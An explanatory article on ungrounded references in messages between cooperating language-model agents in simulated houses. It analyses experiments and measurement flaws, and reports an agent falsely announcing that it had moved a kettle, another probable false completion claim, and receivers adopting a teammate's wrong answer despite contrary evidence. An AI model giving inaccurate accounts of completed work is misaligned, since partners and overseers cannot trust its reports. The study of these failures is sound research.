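# Hallucinated References in Dialogue Between Cooperating Language-Model Agents

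## Two agents, two partial views and a message channel

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model chooses what to do as well as what to say. Two agents sharing a physical task often send each other messages, some of which name objects or places that neither agent has seen. Researchers usually call these mentions hallucinated references. In one simulated house, for example, a robot and a simulated human had to move an electric kettle from the kitchen to the entryway, bring a lamp and a backpack to the same spot, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first time step the robot told its partner, "Phase 1 complete: electric kettle moved to entryway." The robot had not moved anything, and its next message showed that it had no name or location for a kettle. The simulated human had just reported failing to find one in the kitchen.

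Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, recorded this exchange while testing whether conversation helps such pairs. Their agents duplicated each other's actions far less often once they could exchange messages, but they finished fewer tasks. The kettle in the robot's message is an *ungrounded reference*, a mention of something that neither the sender nor the receiver has observed when the message is sent. How a model comes to write one, and why its partner might act on it, depends on what each model has in its prompt at that moment.

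### How a language model controls a robot

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür built their experiment on *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of household tasks from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and adopted its two-layer method of controlling each agent. The upper layer, the planner, is a language model that picks from a short menu of skills, such as Navigate, Pick, Place, Open and Explore. The lower layer carries out the chosen skill in the simulator until it is finished, such as when the robot has reached the table.

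The planner works in a loop called ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions. A program assembles a prompt containing the task instruction, a text description of the house and everything found in it so far, a list of skills with a line on how to call each one, and the history of the agent's earlier thoughts and actions. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning, labeled a thought, and one action. The program parses the action, runs the skill, adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt back to the model. In a sample run from Chang and colleagues, the task concerns a vase, and the agent starts with no objects on its list. The model writes that it should explore a room and returns the action Explore[living_room_1]. The action succeeds, and the result lists four objects, including vase_0, on cabinet_65 in kitchen_1. The next action is Navigate[cabinet_65].

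The description of the house comes from a *world graph*, a tree in which the house branches into rooms, the rooms into furniture, and the furniture into the objects on or in it. Every entry has a *handle*, the simulator's exact name for that thing. In one house, the listing for kitchen_1 includes counter_67, counter_68 and counter_69, then cabinet_70. Skills work only with exact handles, so the Place skill can't use "the counter near the fridge". It can't use counter_70 either, which looks plausible but doesn't exist in that house. An agent telling its partner where to put something should therefore include handles. In one of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's more successful episodes, the robot reported that it had put toy_pineapple_0 on counter_68 and included a ready-made command that its partner could use to place the next toy beside it.

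Chang and colleagues guard against wrong handles in actions. Before each call to the model, they build a grammar from the agent's current world graph and let the model generate only text that fits it, so a Pick command cannot name an object that is missing from the graph. They report that this greatly reduces hallucinations. Free-form messages to a partner have no comparable filter because they are meant to let the sender write anything.

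### The household benchmark

PARTNR contains 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, each with an everyday instruction such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. Some tasks leave the order and the division of labour open. Others require that objects end up next to each other, that steps happen in a set order, or that an agent does something its partner cannot do. A program scores each run by comparing the sequence of simulator states with a list of propositions, such as "the toy pineapple is on the shelves". The run succeeds only if every proposition comes true in the way the instruction demands.

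The two agents have different bodies. One is a simulation of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and the other is a simulated human. Both can explore, carry things, and open and close furniture, but only the human can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off. The robot therefore needs the human whenever a task calls for washing or switching, but the human can do everything the robot can. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür infer that neither agent could solve the tasks alone, which is wrong for the human. Chang and colleagues found that a single language-model agent completed 73 per cent of the tasks. A pair of agents with separate planners and no conversation completed the same share but took longer, 3,295 simulator steps on average against 2,519. So the second agent in PARTNR mostly offers a chance to save time, and the language-model pairs were failing to save time even before they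 had a message channel.

Neither agent sees the whole house. In the *partially observable* version of the benchmark, the planner starts with a list of rooms and furniture, and the agents have to find the movable objects. Chang and colleagues ease this restriction by updating the graph from both agents' cameras, which may explain how a search of the living room turned up a vase in the kitchen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür remove this sharing. Their agents start in different rooms, and each has a private world graph to which it adds only what it has observed itself.

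Their account of the starting point is inconsistent, though. In one passage they write that unvisited rooms are absent from an agent's graph and that the two graphs have nothing in common at first. In another they write that both agents begin with the static room layout, which is how PARTNR normally works. The difference affects the count of hallucinated references. If a robot mentions a kitchen counter before it has entered the kitchen, the counter is already in its record under the second account, but under the first the robot had no source for the handle.

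### Why messages should help

The theoretical case for letting agents talk is strong. Computer scientists model a team like this one as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a finite set of states. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and picks an action, and the two actions together determine, with some probability, the next state and a reward that the whole team shares. An agent's policy is a rule that maps the sequence of observations it has received to its next action. Planning means choosing both rules in advance to maximize the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

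Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem. With one planner and one partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with problem size. Exact methods for the single planner take exponential time in the worst case. The two-agent problem provably has no polynomial-time method and most likely needs doubly exponential time.

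Their proof illustrates where the extra difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with a known NEXP-complete problem, which is to decide whether an enormous square grid can be tiled consistently, given a set of tile types and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. They turn this into a game in which each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and chooses a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares adjoin and the tiles break the rules, or if the top left corner gets the wrong type. Neither agent can see the other's square, so the team is sure to avoid a penalty only if both agents follow one tiling that works across the entire grid. If the agents could tell each other which squares they had drawn, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together, whether or not the whole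 grid could be tiled.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, showed that planning for a team is, in general, NEXP-complete without communication and PSPACE-complete with free communication. Free communication lets every agent send all its observations, so each agent holds the combined history and the team can plan as a single planner with all the views would. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür expect dialogue to help because of this reduction.

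The experiment meets only some of the conditions for this reduction. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without error. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür cite Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) for the reduction. Goldman and Zilberstein found, however, that adding communication does not change the worst-case complexity when messages carry a penalty, so the reduction is not guaranteed in that case. They also proved that when the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than exchanging observations. For example, two robots that want to meet need only send their coordinates. None of these models covers a message about a kettle the sender has never seen, because such a message contributes no observation and may be false.

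Worst-case results are also a poor guide to ordinary housework, which people manage well enough. When Chang and colleagues recruited 129 people to carry out PARTNR tasks in the simulator, pairs needed about 2,370 steps and individuals about 3,050, and both completed 93 per cent of tasks. Each member of a pair had a small window showing the partner's view, so the two were literally pooling their observations, although people may simply be better at dividing up work.

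### The experiment

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür kept PARTNR's tasks and scoring and varied how the agents could communicate. *Silent* agents cannot send messages, but each can still observe what its partner has done to the rooms they share. Under *costed messaging*, sending a message is one of the actions an agent can choose, so an agent that writes to its partner does not start a physical action on that turn. Under *free messaging*, the model's reply must include an action and may also include a message, which does not take the place of the action. A received message appears in the partner's prompt at its next decision, within the record of the partner's own actions and their results.

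The price in costed messaging is lower than it sounds. A message uses one step from a budget of 10,000, and in the episode with the toy pineapple the robot sent two messages three steps apart. Chang and colleagues' averages for a pair without messages work out at more than 200 simulator steps for each planning decision. What the sender gives up, then, is mostly the turn. (A conference poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür puts the budget at 2,000 steps, but the pineapple episode ran for 6,869, so the larger figure must be the right one for that run.)

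A *sparing* prompt told the agents to send messages only when necessary, and an *encouraging* prompt invited them to write more often. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in five conditions, which were no messaging and each of the two kinds of messaging under each prompt. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with no messaging and with both kinds of messaging, but only under the sparing prompt. The caption to the main results labels the ordinary free-messaging condition "structurally-encouraged", although the methods section says it used the sparing prompt. If the caption is right, a comparison between costed and free messaging mixes the effect of the message cost with the effect of encouraging more messages.

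The researchers used 100 episodes from PARTNR's validation set, drawn from four task families, and fixed the selection before running anything. For the Sonnet comparisons, they removed 20 episodes that did not end properly in at least one of the messaging conditions. They removed these from every condition, so all conditions were compared on the same 80 tasks. However, they considered only runs with messages when deciding which episodes to remove. If the unfinished runs were mostly failures, leaving them out makes messaging look better than it was.

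All the agents had perfect motor skills, so when the model chose to pick up a cup, the simulator always carried out the action. This helps considerably. When Chang and colleagues replaced perfect skills with learned ones, the success rate of their pairs fell from 73 to 57 per cent. Perfect skills also make failures easier to interpret, since any failure must come from the planning or the messages.

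The paper appeared in 2026, but its three planners date from 2024, so its rates of ungrounded references and failed tasks do not describe current models. The design is more durable because it keeps a separate record of what each agent has observed, which lets researchers check every handle in every message.

### Three kinds of hallucination

The robot's message about the kettle has two separate faults, and the literature calls both "hallucination". The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses "execution hallucination" for an agent's claim to have completed a stage that it never carried out, and "communication hallucination" for the exchange of inaccurate, misleading or fabricated information between agents. Chang and colleagues use "hallucination" for a task instruction to take clothes to the washing machine in a house without one. Dongre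 and Hakkani-Tür use it for handles that neither agent has observed, whether or not the object exists, though in their poster they prefer "ungrounded references" for the whole group.

Three cases are worth distinguishing. An *invented reference* names something that does not exist in the scene, like the washing machine or the counter_70 of the earlier example. A *forecast reference* names something that the agents have not found yet but expect to find, usually because the instruction mentions it. Forecast references can be sensible. An agent that offers to look for the lamp in the living room is dividing up the search, and two agents could hardly plan a search without mentioning unseen objects. A *false completion claim* is a message saying that a step of the task is done when it is not. A count of ungrounded references will miss such a claim if it names only objects that both agents have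 seen.

The kettle message combines a forecast reference with a false completion claim. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's annotation of the episode adds that the simulator contained no electric kettle at any step, which would make the reference an invented one. That is hard to reconcile with how Chang and colleagues prepared the benchmark. They checked in the simulator that every entity in a task's scoring program existed, and human annotators then reviewed all the validation tasks. "Forecast" is probably the safer label. In either case, the damaging part of the message was the claim that the kettle had moved. If the robot had written that it was looking for the kettle, it would have mentioned the same unseen object without misleading anyone about the state of the task.

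## What the agents' messages refer to

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked every handle in their agents' messages against what the two agents had observed by then. Each handle falls into one of four classes: both agents had seen the entity, only the sender had, only the receiver had, or neither had. A message can pass on an observation only through handles that the sender alone has seen. Handles that both have seen are common ground, which helps with dividing up work but is not news. Handles that neither has seen are the ungrounded references. The counts for the main runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

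| Who had seen the entity | Costed messaging | Free messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Sender only | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Receiver only | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither agent | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |
| All handles | 511 | 375 |

In every messaging condition, including those with the encouraging prompt, 60 to 69 per cent of the handles referred to something that neither agent had seen. Each mention is counted separately, so an agent that names the same missing lamp in five messages adds five to the total.

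By Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's own counts, free messaging produced fewer ungrounded handles than costed messaging (245 against 337), although they write in an appendix that it produced more because the agents wrote more often. The agents did write more often when messaging was free, averaging 13.4 messages per episode against 3.8, but they used far fewer handles per message. If the counts cover the 80 episodes that all conditions share, the agents used about 1.7 handles per costed message and 0.3 per free message.

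### An episode that succeeded anyway

In the toy pineapple episode, the agents used costed messaging and had to put the pineapple next to some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. At step 2,403 the robot proposed placing the pineapple on the kitchen counter first and then sending instructions for the toy food, and the simulated human agreed to wait. At step 2,724 the robot reported that toy_pineapple_0 was on counter_68 in kitchen_1 and gave the command for placing toy_food_1 beside it. Of the four handles in this message, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count two that only the sender had seen and two that neither agent had seen.

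Three steps later, the robot wrote that the two toys were next to each other on counter_68 and that its partner could start on the shelves. This message repeats three of the four handles, all but kitchen_1. Two of the three count as seen only by the sender, and one as seen by neither agent.

Comparing the two messages reveals one of the ungrounded handles. Leaving out kitchen_1 lowered the "neither" count by one and did not change the "sender only" count. Unless an agent made a relevant observation in those three steps, kitchen_1 must have been in the "neither" class. Yet the robot had just put a toy on a counter in that room, so either the observation sets leave out rooms or the check used an outdated copy of the robot's world graph.

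Rooms and furniture can also belong to this class when the agents know the layout in advance, as in the PARTNR experiments in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026). Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give conflicting accounts of the starting point, so it is unclear whether their agents knew the layout in advance.

The other ungrounded handle was probably toy_food_1, since the robot had already interacted with the pineapple and the counter. The toy food must have existed, because the pair later satisfied every proposition in the task. (Without messages, the agents satisfied a third of them.) The reference therefore looks like a useful forecast, since the partner learned from it which object to fetch and where to put it.

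The message at step 2,727 is harder to excuse because it is probably a false completion claim, like the one about the kettle. If neither agent had seen the toy food, the robot had no basis for reporting that it was in place. The human may instead have already put it there, in which case the human had seen it and the handle is in the wrong class. This is less likely, because fetching a toy normally takes far more than three simulator steps. The message did not stop the pair from finishing.

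So the "neither" class in a successful episode contained a room that the robot had been working in and, most likely, a real toy that the agents had yet to find. The figure of 60 to 69 per cent therefore does not measure how often the agents invented things. In their poster, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe these references as "hallucinated or forecasted", which still does not separate the two kinds.

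The simulator has a complete list of what is in each house, so Dongre and Hakkani-Tür could have looked up each ungrounded handle to find which ones refer to nothing. They use such a list when they define individual kinds of failure, but they give no breakdown for the 337 and 245 handles. The published counts therefore don't show whether the share of pure inventions is small or large.

### References in ordinary words

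The counts also leave out most of what the agents talked about under free messaging. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür extract references with a regular expression, a pattern-matching rule that here finds only text in the format of a handle. It picks up toy_pineapple_0 but not "the toy pineapple". The robot's opening message in the pineapple episode mentions both toys, the counter and the shelves in plain English, so it adds nothing to the counts. The counts miss most of the references in the kettle episode for the same reason.

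To see how much the rule misses, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür took 60 messages from other episodes, 11 with costed and 49 with free messaging. They gave each one to a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the task instruction and both agents' world graphs at the time of the message. This model, the judge, had to find every reference, in whatever form, and sort it into the same four classes. It found 206 references where the rule had found 63:

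| Who had seen the entity | Pattern matching | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 10 | 18 |
| Sender only | 10 | 17 |
| Receiver only | 1 | 3 |
| Neither agent | 42 | 168 |
| All references | 63 | 206 |

The judge found every handle that the rule found. The rule caught 73 per cent of the judge's references under costed messaging, but only 15 per cent under free messaging. If these rates hold for all the messages, the full counts would rise to about 700 references under costed messaging and 2,500 under free messaging. These estimates are rough, especially the one for costed messaging, which depends on 11 messages. But they suggest that the appendix is right about references in general, even though it is wrong about handles.

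The share of ungrounded references also rises, from 67 per cent with the rule to 82 per cent with the judge. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that their main figures understate the burden of hallucination in free messages. The figures do understate the number of ungrounded references, but the researchers also say that free messaging mainly adds forecasts based on the instruction, such as "the lamp". Counting ordinary words therefore raises the measured share of ungrounded references, but inventions probably make up a smaller part of them.

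Ordinary words are also harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list the ambiguity of natural language among the causes of communication hallucinations. A house may contain several lamps, and if the sender has seen one and the receiver another, "the lamp" could belong in any of three classes, depending on which lamp the judge takes it to mean. There are no human labels to compare with the judge's classifications, so its error rate is unknown. Its agreement with the rule on handles is only modest reassurance, since handles are easier to classify.

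### Whether the messages contain news

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür turn the four classes into two measures of how useful a message is. *Information novelty* is the share of a message's handles that only the sender has seen:

information novelty = handles seen by the sender only ÷ all handles in the message

The robot's message at step 2,724 scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50. Its message at step 2,727 scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, even though it names nothing that the earlier one had not. The formula counts an entity as new if the receiver has not seen it, even if the sender has already mentioned it. A repeated message can therefore count as new until the receiver sees the entities it names. The score also does not depend on whether the message is true, so a message that falsely claims a task is complete can score well if it names two real toys.

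Pooled over all handles in the main runs, novelty is 0.12 under costed messaging and 0.08 under free messaging. In the 60-message sample, novelty for costed messages is almost the same with either extraction method, at 0.175 with the rule and 0.182 with the judge. For free messages it falls from 0.130 with the rule to 0.046 with the judge, because so many of the additional references the judge finds are to things that neither agent has found.

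*Belief-sensitive messaging* is about selection. A sender has seen some things that its partner has seen too and some that its partner has not, and the measure shows which kind its messages favour. The score is positive if mentions lean towards what the receiver lacks, negative if they lean towards common ground, and zero if they lean neither way. A simple version can be worked out from the pooled counts:

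share of news = handles seen by the sender only ÷ (handles seen by the sender only + handles seen by both)

This gives 35 per cent (59 ÷ 169) under costed messaging and 25 per cent (31 ÷ 126) under free messaging. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's scores use a different scale but also fall, from −0.085 to −0.232. Ungrounded handles barely affect this measure, so it reflects a separate weakness in the messages.

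The agents tag each message with its purpose, so the scores can be broken down by type. Under costed messaging, plans score −0.155 and status reports score +0.001. The near-zero score means only that status reports did not favour common ground as plans did, so Dongre and Hakkani-Tür overstate the result when they call status reports the main place where information passes between the agents. Under free messaging, status reports drop to −0.194, reports of being blocked fall from −0.065 to −0.156, and confirmations fall from −0.009 to −0.252.

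Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the drop to repetition. When sending a message uses up a turn, an agent has a reason not to send the same report twice, but with free messages the agents repeatedly sent nearly identical updates. Repetition alone should not lower the score, though, if a handle counts as news until the receiver has seen the entity, as in the pineapple episode. More likely, the agents kept reporting things after both had seen them. The free-messaging scores also depend on the small minority of references that the agents wrote as handles, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the conversation.

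A negative score isn't always a fault. An agent that writes "I'll take the plates, you wash the cups" may be mentioning only things both agents have seen, but the message can still stop them from reaching for the same plate. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür list the negative score for plans under inadequate information sharing, but plans also help agents coordinate. The fall in status reports is more worrying because their purpose is to tell the partner what has changed.

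### Objects that the instruction names

The most obvious source of an ungrounded reference is the task instruction, which names objects before either agent has seen them. In PARTNR the named objects usually exist, but ensuring this took considerable work. Chang and colleagues had a language model write the instructions from a list of each house's contents, and they discarded or edited about 90 per cent of its free-form attempts. Some called for a room the house did not have, and others for an action the simulator could not perform, such as folding. When the model instead adapted a verified instruction to a new house, they discarded or edited about 10 per cent.

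Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested what models do when the instruction names something that really is absent. Each prompt combined a household task with a list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. The model had to translate the task into formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", for a separate planning program to carry out. Chakraborty and colleagues started from prompts in which the task and the scene matched, and then created mismatches in four ways:

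- They added irrelevant objects to the instruction, such as a microwave that the scene did not contain.
- They removed an object that the task needed from the scene list.
- They replaced object names in the list with synonyms, so that "soap" became "detergent".
- They swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated scene, so that a task about laundry came with a table, a cupboard and a plate.

This produced 2,574 prompts from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, which they gave to 12 models. Among these were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Mistral Large, both of which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also used. The table shows how often an absent object, or the old name of a renamed one, turned up in these two models' goals on the VirtualHome tasks:

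| Mismatch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object added to the instruction | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Needed object removed from the scene | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| Objects renamed | 36.6% | 17.1% |
| Unrelated scene | 40.1% | 67.8% |

Sonnet almost never set a goal involving an irrelevant microwave, but it used a missing object nearly half the time when the task depended on it. So it was not simply copying every noun in the instruction. Objects absent from the scene made up 2.1 per cent of all the objects in Sonnet's goals with the original prompts, 16.6 per cent with a needed object removed and 14.4 per cent with an unrelated scene.

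The type of instruction mattered greatly. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, Sonnet named only 3.3 per cent of the removed objects, and none when the scene was unrelated. BEHAVIOR's instructions, such as placing a modem under a table, are already close to the formal goals. In a VirtualHome task such as writing an email, the model has to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this is where it fills in missing objects. PARTNR's everyday instructions probably fall in between, since they usually name the objects but the agents still have to find them.

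The models also made up names for missing objects, using the same format as the real entries. One model, asked to shelve some books without bumping into a printer that was not there, wrote a goal about printer.n.01_1. When the instruction mentioned "books" and the scene had none, a model created book.n.01_1 and book.n.01_2. A handle in a message is therefore weak evidence that the sender found it in its world graph, because a model can construct one from the instruction and the pattern of the surrounding names.

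Two small models that write out their reasoning show how this can happen. One is a version of LLaMA and the other a version of Qwen, both trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Given a laundry task and a scene without a washing machine, each wrote that the machine was not on the list. One then reasoned that it was "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it", and the other that it might be part of the scene after all. Both gave the instruction more weight than the list. Sonnet's errors may have a different cause, since these models are small and the scene is unrelated.

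Specific correction worked much better than a general warning. Llama-3-8B named 37 per cent of the removed objects at first, and 31 per cent after a general warning that its answer did not match the scene. When Chakraborty and colleagues listed the absent objects it had used, the rate fell to 5 per cent. With an unrelated scene, the same specific correction reduced the share of absent objects it named from 66 per cent to 25 per cent. Such correction requires a complete list of the objects in the scene, which neither of two agents searching a house has.

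This is also why HEAL's percentages do not apply to PARTNR. HEAL's list is complete, so a goal involving an unlisted washing machine is an error, whereas in a partly explored house an unlisted lamp may be in the next room, and mentioning it is reasonable. HEAL's models also answered a single prompt, with no partner and no chance to look around. HEAL does show that one of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's own models often treats a needed object as present when its prompt gives it good reason not to.

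Plans that named no absent objects could still be bad. Of the answers Sonnet gave without naming an absent object when a needed one had been removed, only 6 per cent declined the task or left the goals empty. Chakraborty and colleagues count an empty answer as the correct one here, which is strict, since part of a task may still be worth doing. But some of the substitutes were plainly wrong, as when a model that could not find a washing machine turned on the shower.

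### Guesses about where things are kept

An agent looking for a mug also has to decide where to look, and a language model can use general knowledge to guess. It may tell its partner to check an upper cabinet before either of them has opened one. Such guesses are better than chance but often wrong, even when people make them. For *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 examples from 74 people's kitchens, each with a photograph, an item and the place where the owner kept it. The photographs showed an average of about 19 drawers, cabinets and other containers, so a random choice would be right about 5 per cent of the time. Human guessers were right about 30 per cent of the time.

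The people guessing did not agree much with each other either. Their agreement on these photographs was 0.37, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a larger set of kitchen pictures, agreement was 0.48 for plates and 0.27 for Tupperware. A sender that names a particular cabinet is therefore likely to be wrong even if its general knowledge is as good as a person's.

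Knowing where things belong in a tidy kitchen may help even less in PARTNR, because Chang and colleagues' generator arranges objects to suit the task. For an instruction to clear dishes from the living room, it puts dishes in the living room and adds unrelated objects as clutter. An instruction that gives the starting place is often a better guide here than common sense. Common sense helps least in TEACh, a benchmark of household tasks with dialogue, where objects start in random positions and a potato may be in the garbage bin. The system in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) therefore takes object locations only from the dialogue, not from a model's general knowledge.

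Where common sense does help, a planner can use it without treating it as fact. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that a container holds the target. The planner combines this with the cost of travelling to the container and searching it:

expected cost = travel + search + (1 − probability of finding the object) × expected cost of continuing elsewhere

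With a probability for each cabinet, the robot can do better by checking a nearby cabinet with a modest chance before a distant one with a good chance. If the first is empty, it moves on to the next. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents have no such probabilities to send. An agent can write that the mug is "probably" in the cabinet, but if it writes only that the mug is there, its partner cannot tell whether it saw the mug or guessed.

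## How a received message changes an agent's beliefs

Once a message has arrived, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's records make no distinction between what the sender saw and what it guessed. They define a receiver's *belief set* with a single rule:

belief set = entities the agent has observed ∪ entities named in messages it has received

The symbol ∪ combines the two groups. In the toy pineapple episode, the robot's report about the pineapple added four handles to the simulated human's belief set, including toy_food_1, although the human had seen none of them.

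The rule applies regardless of what a message says about an entity, so "lamp_0 is on table_3", "Have you seen lamp_0?" and "There is no lamp_0 here" would all add lamp_0. Belief sets never shrink, so a correction can't remove an entity. Repetition makes no difference, because a set either contains an entity or doesn't. Comparing an agent's belief set with its observation set shows which entities the agent knows only from its partner, but neither set records whether the partner had seen them.

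The sets also contain only entities, not facts about them. The robot's next message claimed that the two toys were already side by side, but it left the human's belief set unchanged because it named nothing new. The robot's claim to have moved the electric kettle also had no effect, because it used the kettle's ordinary name instead of a handle. The measure of belief therefore captures neither claim, although one was false and the other probably false.

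A message adds the objects it mentions to the receiver's belief set but not to the sender's. When the robot mentioned toy_food_1, which it had probably not seen, the toy therefore entered only the human's belief set. This lowers the overlap between the two sets. It is also odd, because a robot that asks its partner to move a toy presumably expects the toy to exist. If the human had replied "I'll fetch toy_food_1", the toy would have entered the robot's belief set too, even though the human knew of it only from the robot.

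Another problem with Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's formal definition is that it makes the entities named in a message a subset of the entities in the house. Taken literally, this would keep an invented handle such as counter_70 out of every belief set, so every ungrounded handle in their counts would refer to something real. The definition is probably loosely written, because the pattern-matching rule picks up any text in the right format, and they say that hallucinated handles inflate the belief sets.

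### What the receiving model gets

Researchers calculate the belief set from the logs afterwards, and it never appears in an agent's prompt. When a message arrives, the receiving model gets only the text and makes a new planning decision. The message adds nothing to the receiver's world graph, so a prompt can contain an object list with no kettle and, further down, a message that the kettle is in the entryway.

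The model may rely on the received message, doubt it, ignore it or misread it. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), whose agents keep written records of who believes what, includes an example of misreading. One agent, Alice, wrote that she was exploring an office and would carry objects to the bed. Her partner then recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office.

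Dongre and Hakkani-Tür never ask a receiver what it believes. Their belief set lists what an agent has seen and what its partner has mentioned by handle, so it can include things the receiver doubts and omit things it has accepted. In the kettle episode, the human's later messages are better evidence of what it believed than its belief set is. It had reported that it could not find the kettle, but after the robot's claim it wrote that this phase was complete and moved on to the lamp.

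### How to test what a receiver believes

To test directly whether a message changed the receiver's beliefs, researchers could ask it about the same fact before and after the message, and compare its answers with those from a run without the message. The receiver should be able to answer "I don't know", and its answers should be private, since an agent may agree in public simply to keep the work moving.

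Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used much of this design with groups of five agents in *When Truth Is Distributed*. In each of 120 stories, an object moves between containers and each agent sees only some of the moves. The agents privately state where the object ended up, or answer "unknown", first from their own observations, then after reading each other's testimony, and again after each of three rounds of discussion. Before the testimony, more than 75 per cent of the answers were "unknown". When all the agents were honest, most of the group ended up with the right answer in 72.5 per cent of runs. When one well-informed agent lied, this fell to 14.2 per cent, counting only the other four agents' answers. Most of this difference was already present after the agents read the testimony, before any discussion.

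An agent can give a different answer when asked the same question again. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) returned to 220 cases in which agents had accepted a false claim that someone was travelling all week. The agents repeated the false answer only 58 per cent of the time when asked again with the complete conversation in the prompt, and 2 per cent of the time when selected messages were removed. Such a belief seems to last only as long as the text supporting it stays in the prompt, and even then it is unstable.

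Actions provide a second test. An agent that believes the kettle is in the entryway should stop searching the kitchen and go to the entryway when it needs the kettle. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traced agents' actions to a false report in this way. The report led agents configured to trust its source to make about 900 futile attempts per run, while agents configured to distrust the source made none. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür could run a similar test on their existing logs by comparing where receivers searched after an ungrounded reference with where they searched in the silent run of the same episode.

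### Adopting a partner's error despite good evidence

The best direct evidence that receivers adopt a partner's mistakes comes from question answering. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft an answer and a second model, the receiver, give the final one. The receiver also had its own evidence, such as the passages containing the answer. The researchers kept the question and the evidence fixed and changed only the message, which was either the draft, a blank placeholder, or a rewritten draft with the opposite conclusion.

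The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. One tests writing database queries, and the others test reading, mostly with questions that require combining facts from several passages. In the main runs GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts, and even without any planted errors they were wrong for between 13 and 61 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

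Gong and colleagues tested what each receiver could do alone by running every question three times without a message. They counted a question as solvable if at least two answers were right, which gave 2,667 solvable cases across the five receivers. With the draft in the prompt, the receivers got 297 of these (11 per cent) wrong. Kimi had the highest error rate on any one benchmark, at 32 per cent on database queries.

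The abstract presents this 32 per cent as the effect of incorrect messages, but the figure covers every query that Kimi could write alone, including those with a correct draft. The effect of a wrong draft is therefore likely to be larger. Gong and colleagues report the wrong drafts separately for GPT-4o-mini. It could write 17 of the 92 queries with wrong drafts without help, but got 11 of those 17 wrong after seeing the draft.

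In 77 of 82 harmful changes that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft, so distraction alone does not explain the errors. Reversing the draft's conclusion had a similar effect. On HotpotQA, one of the reading benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini answered 91 per cent of questions correctly with no message, 96 per cent when the draft was right, and 57 per cent when the draft's conclusion was changed to a wrong one.

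Labelling the message as unreliable hardly helped. The next table covers HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer alone but the draft got wrong. It shows how many the receiver then got wrong under different descriptions of the draft:

| Receiver | Questions | No message | From a teammate | From an unverified tool | From a teammate, with a note that the evidence takes precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
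| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Answering before seeing the draft did not protect the receiver either, and step-by-step reasoning was an unreliable defence. DeepSeek and Kimi usually cited the relevant evidence and followed the draft anyway. One question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then gave the same answer "for consistency". Another question asked about the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*. Working alone, DeepSeek had correctly named the actress's husband. After seeing a draft that said Rhett Butler, it treated the question as being about the character.

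The prompts may have encouraged some of this. On three benchmarks, they presented the draft as an "Initial Answer" below instructions for extracting a final one, so a receiver could have interpreted its task as tidying up the draft. But the prompt for database queries said the draft might be wrong and should be corrected if necessary, and that benchmark had the highest rate of harm.

When the receivers had no evidence of their own, seeing the draft also helped them, raising their accuracy by 11 to 76 percentage points. When they had evidence, the help and the harm almost cancelled out, with an average change of −0.6 points.

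### From questions to houses

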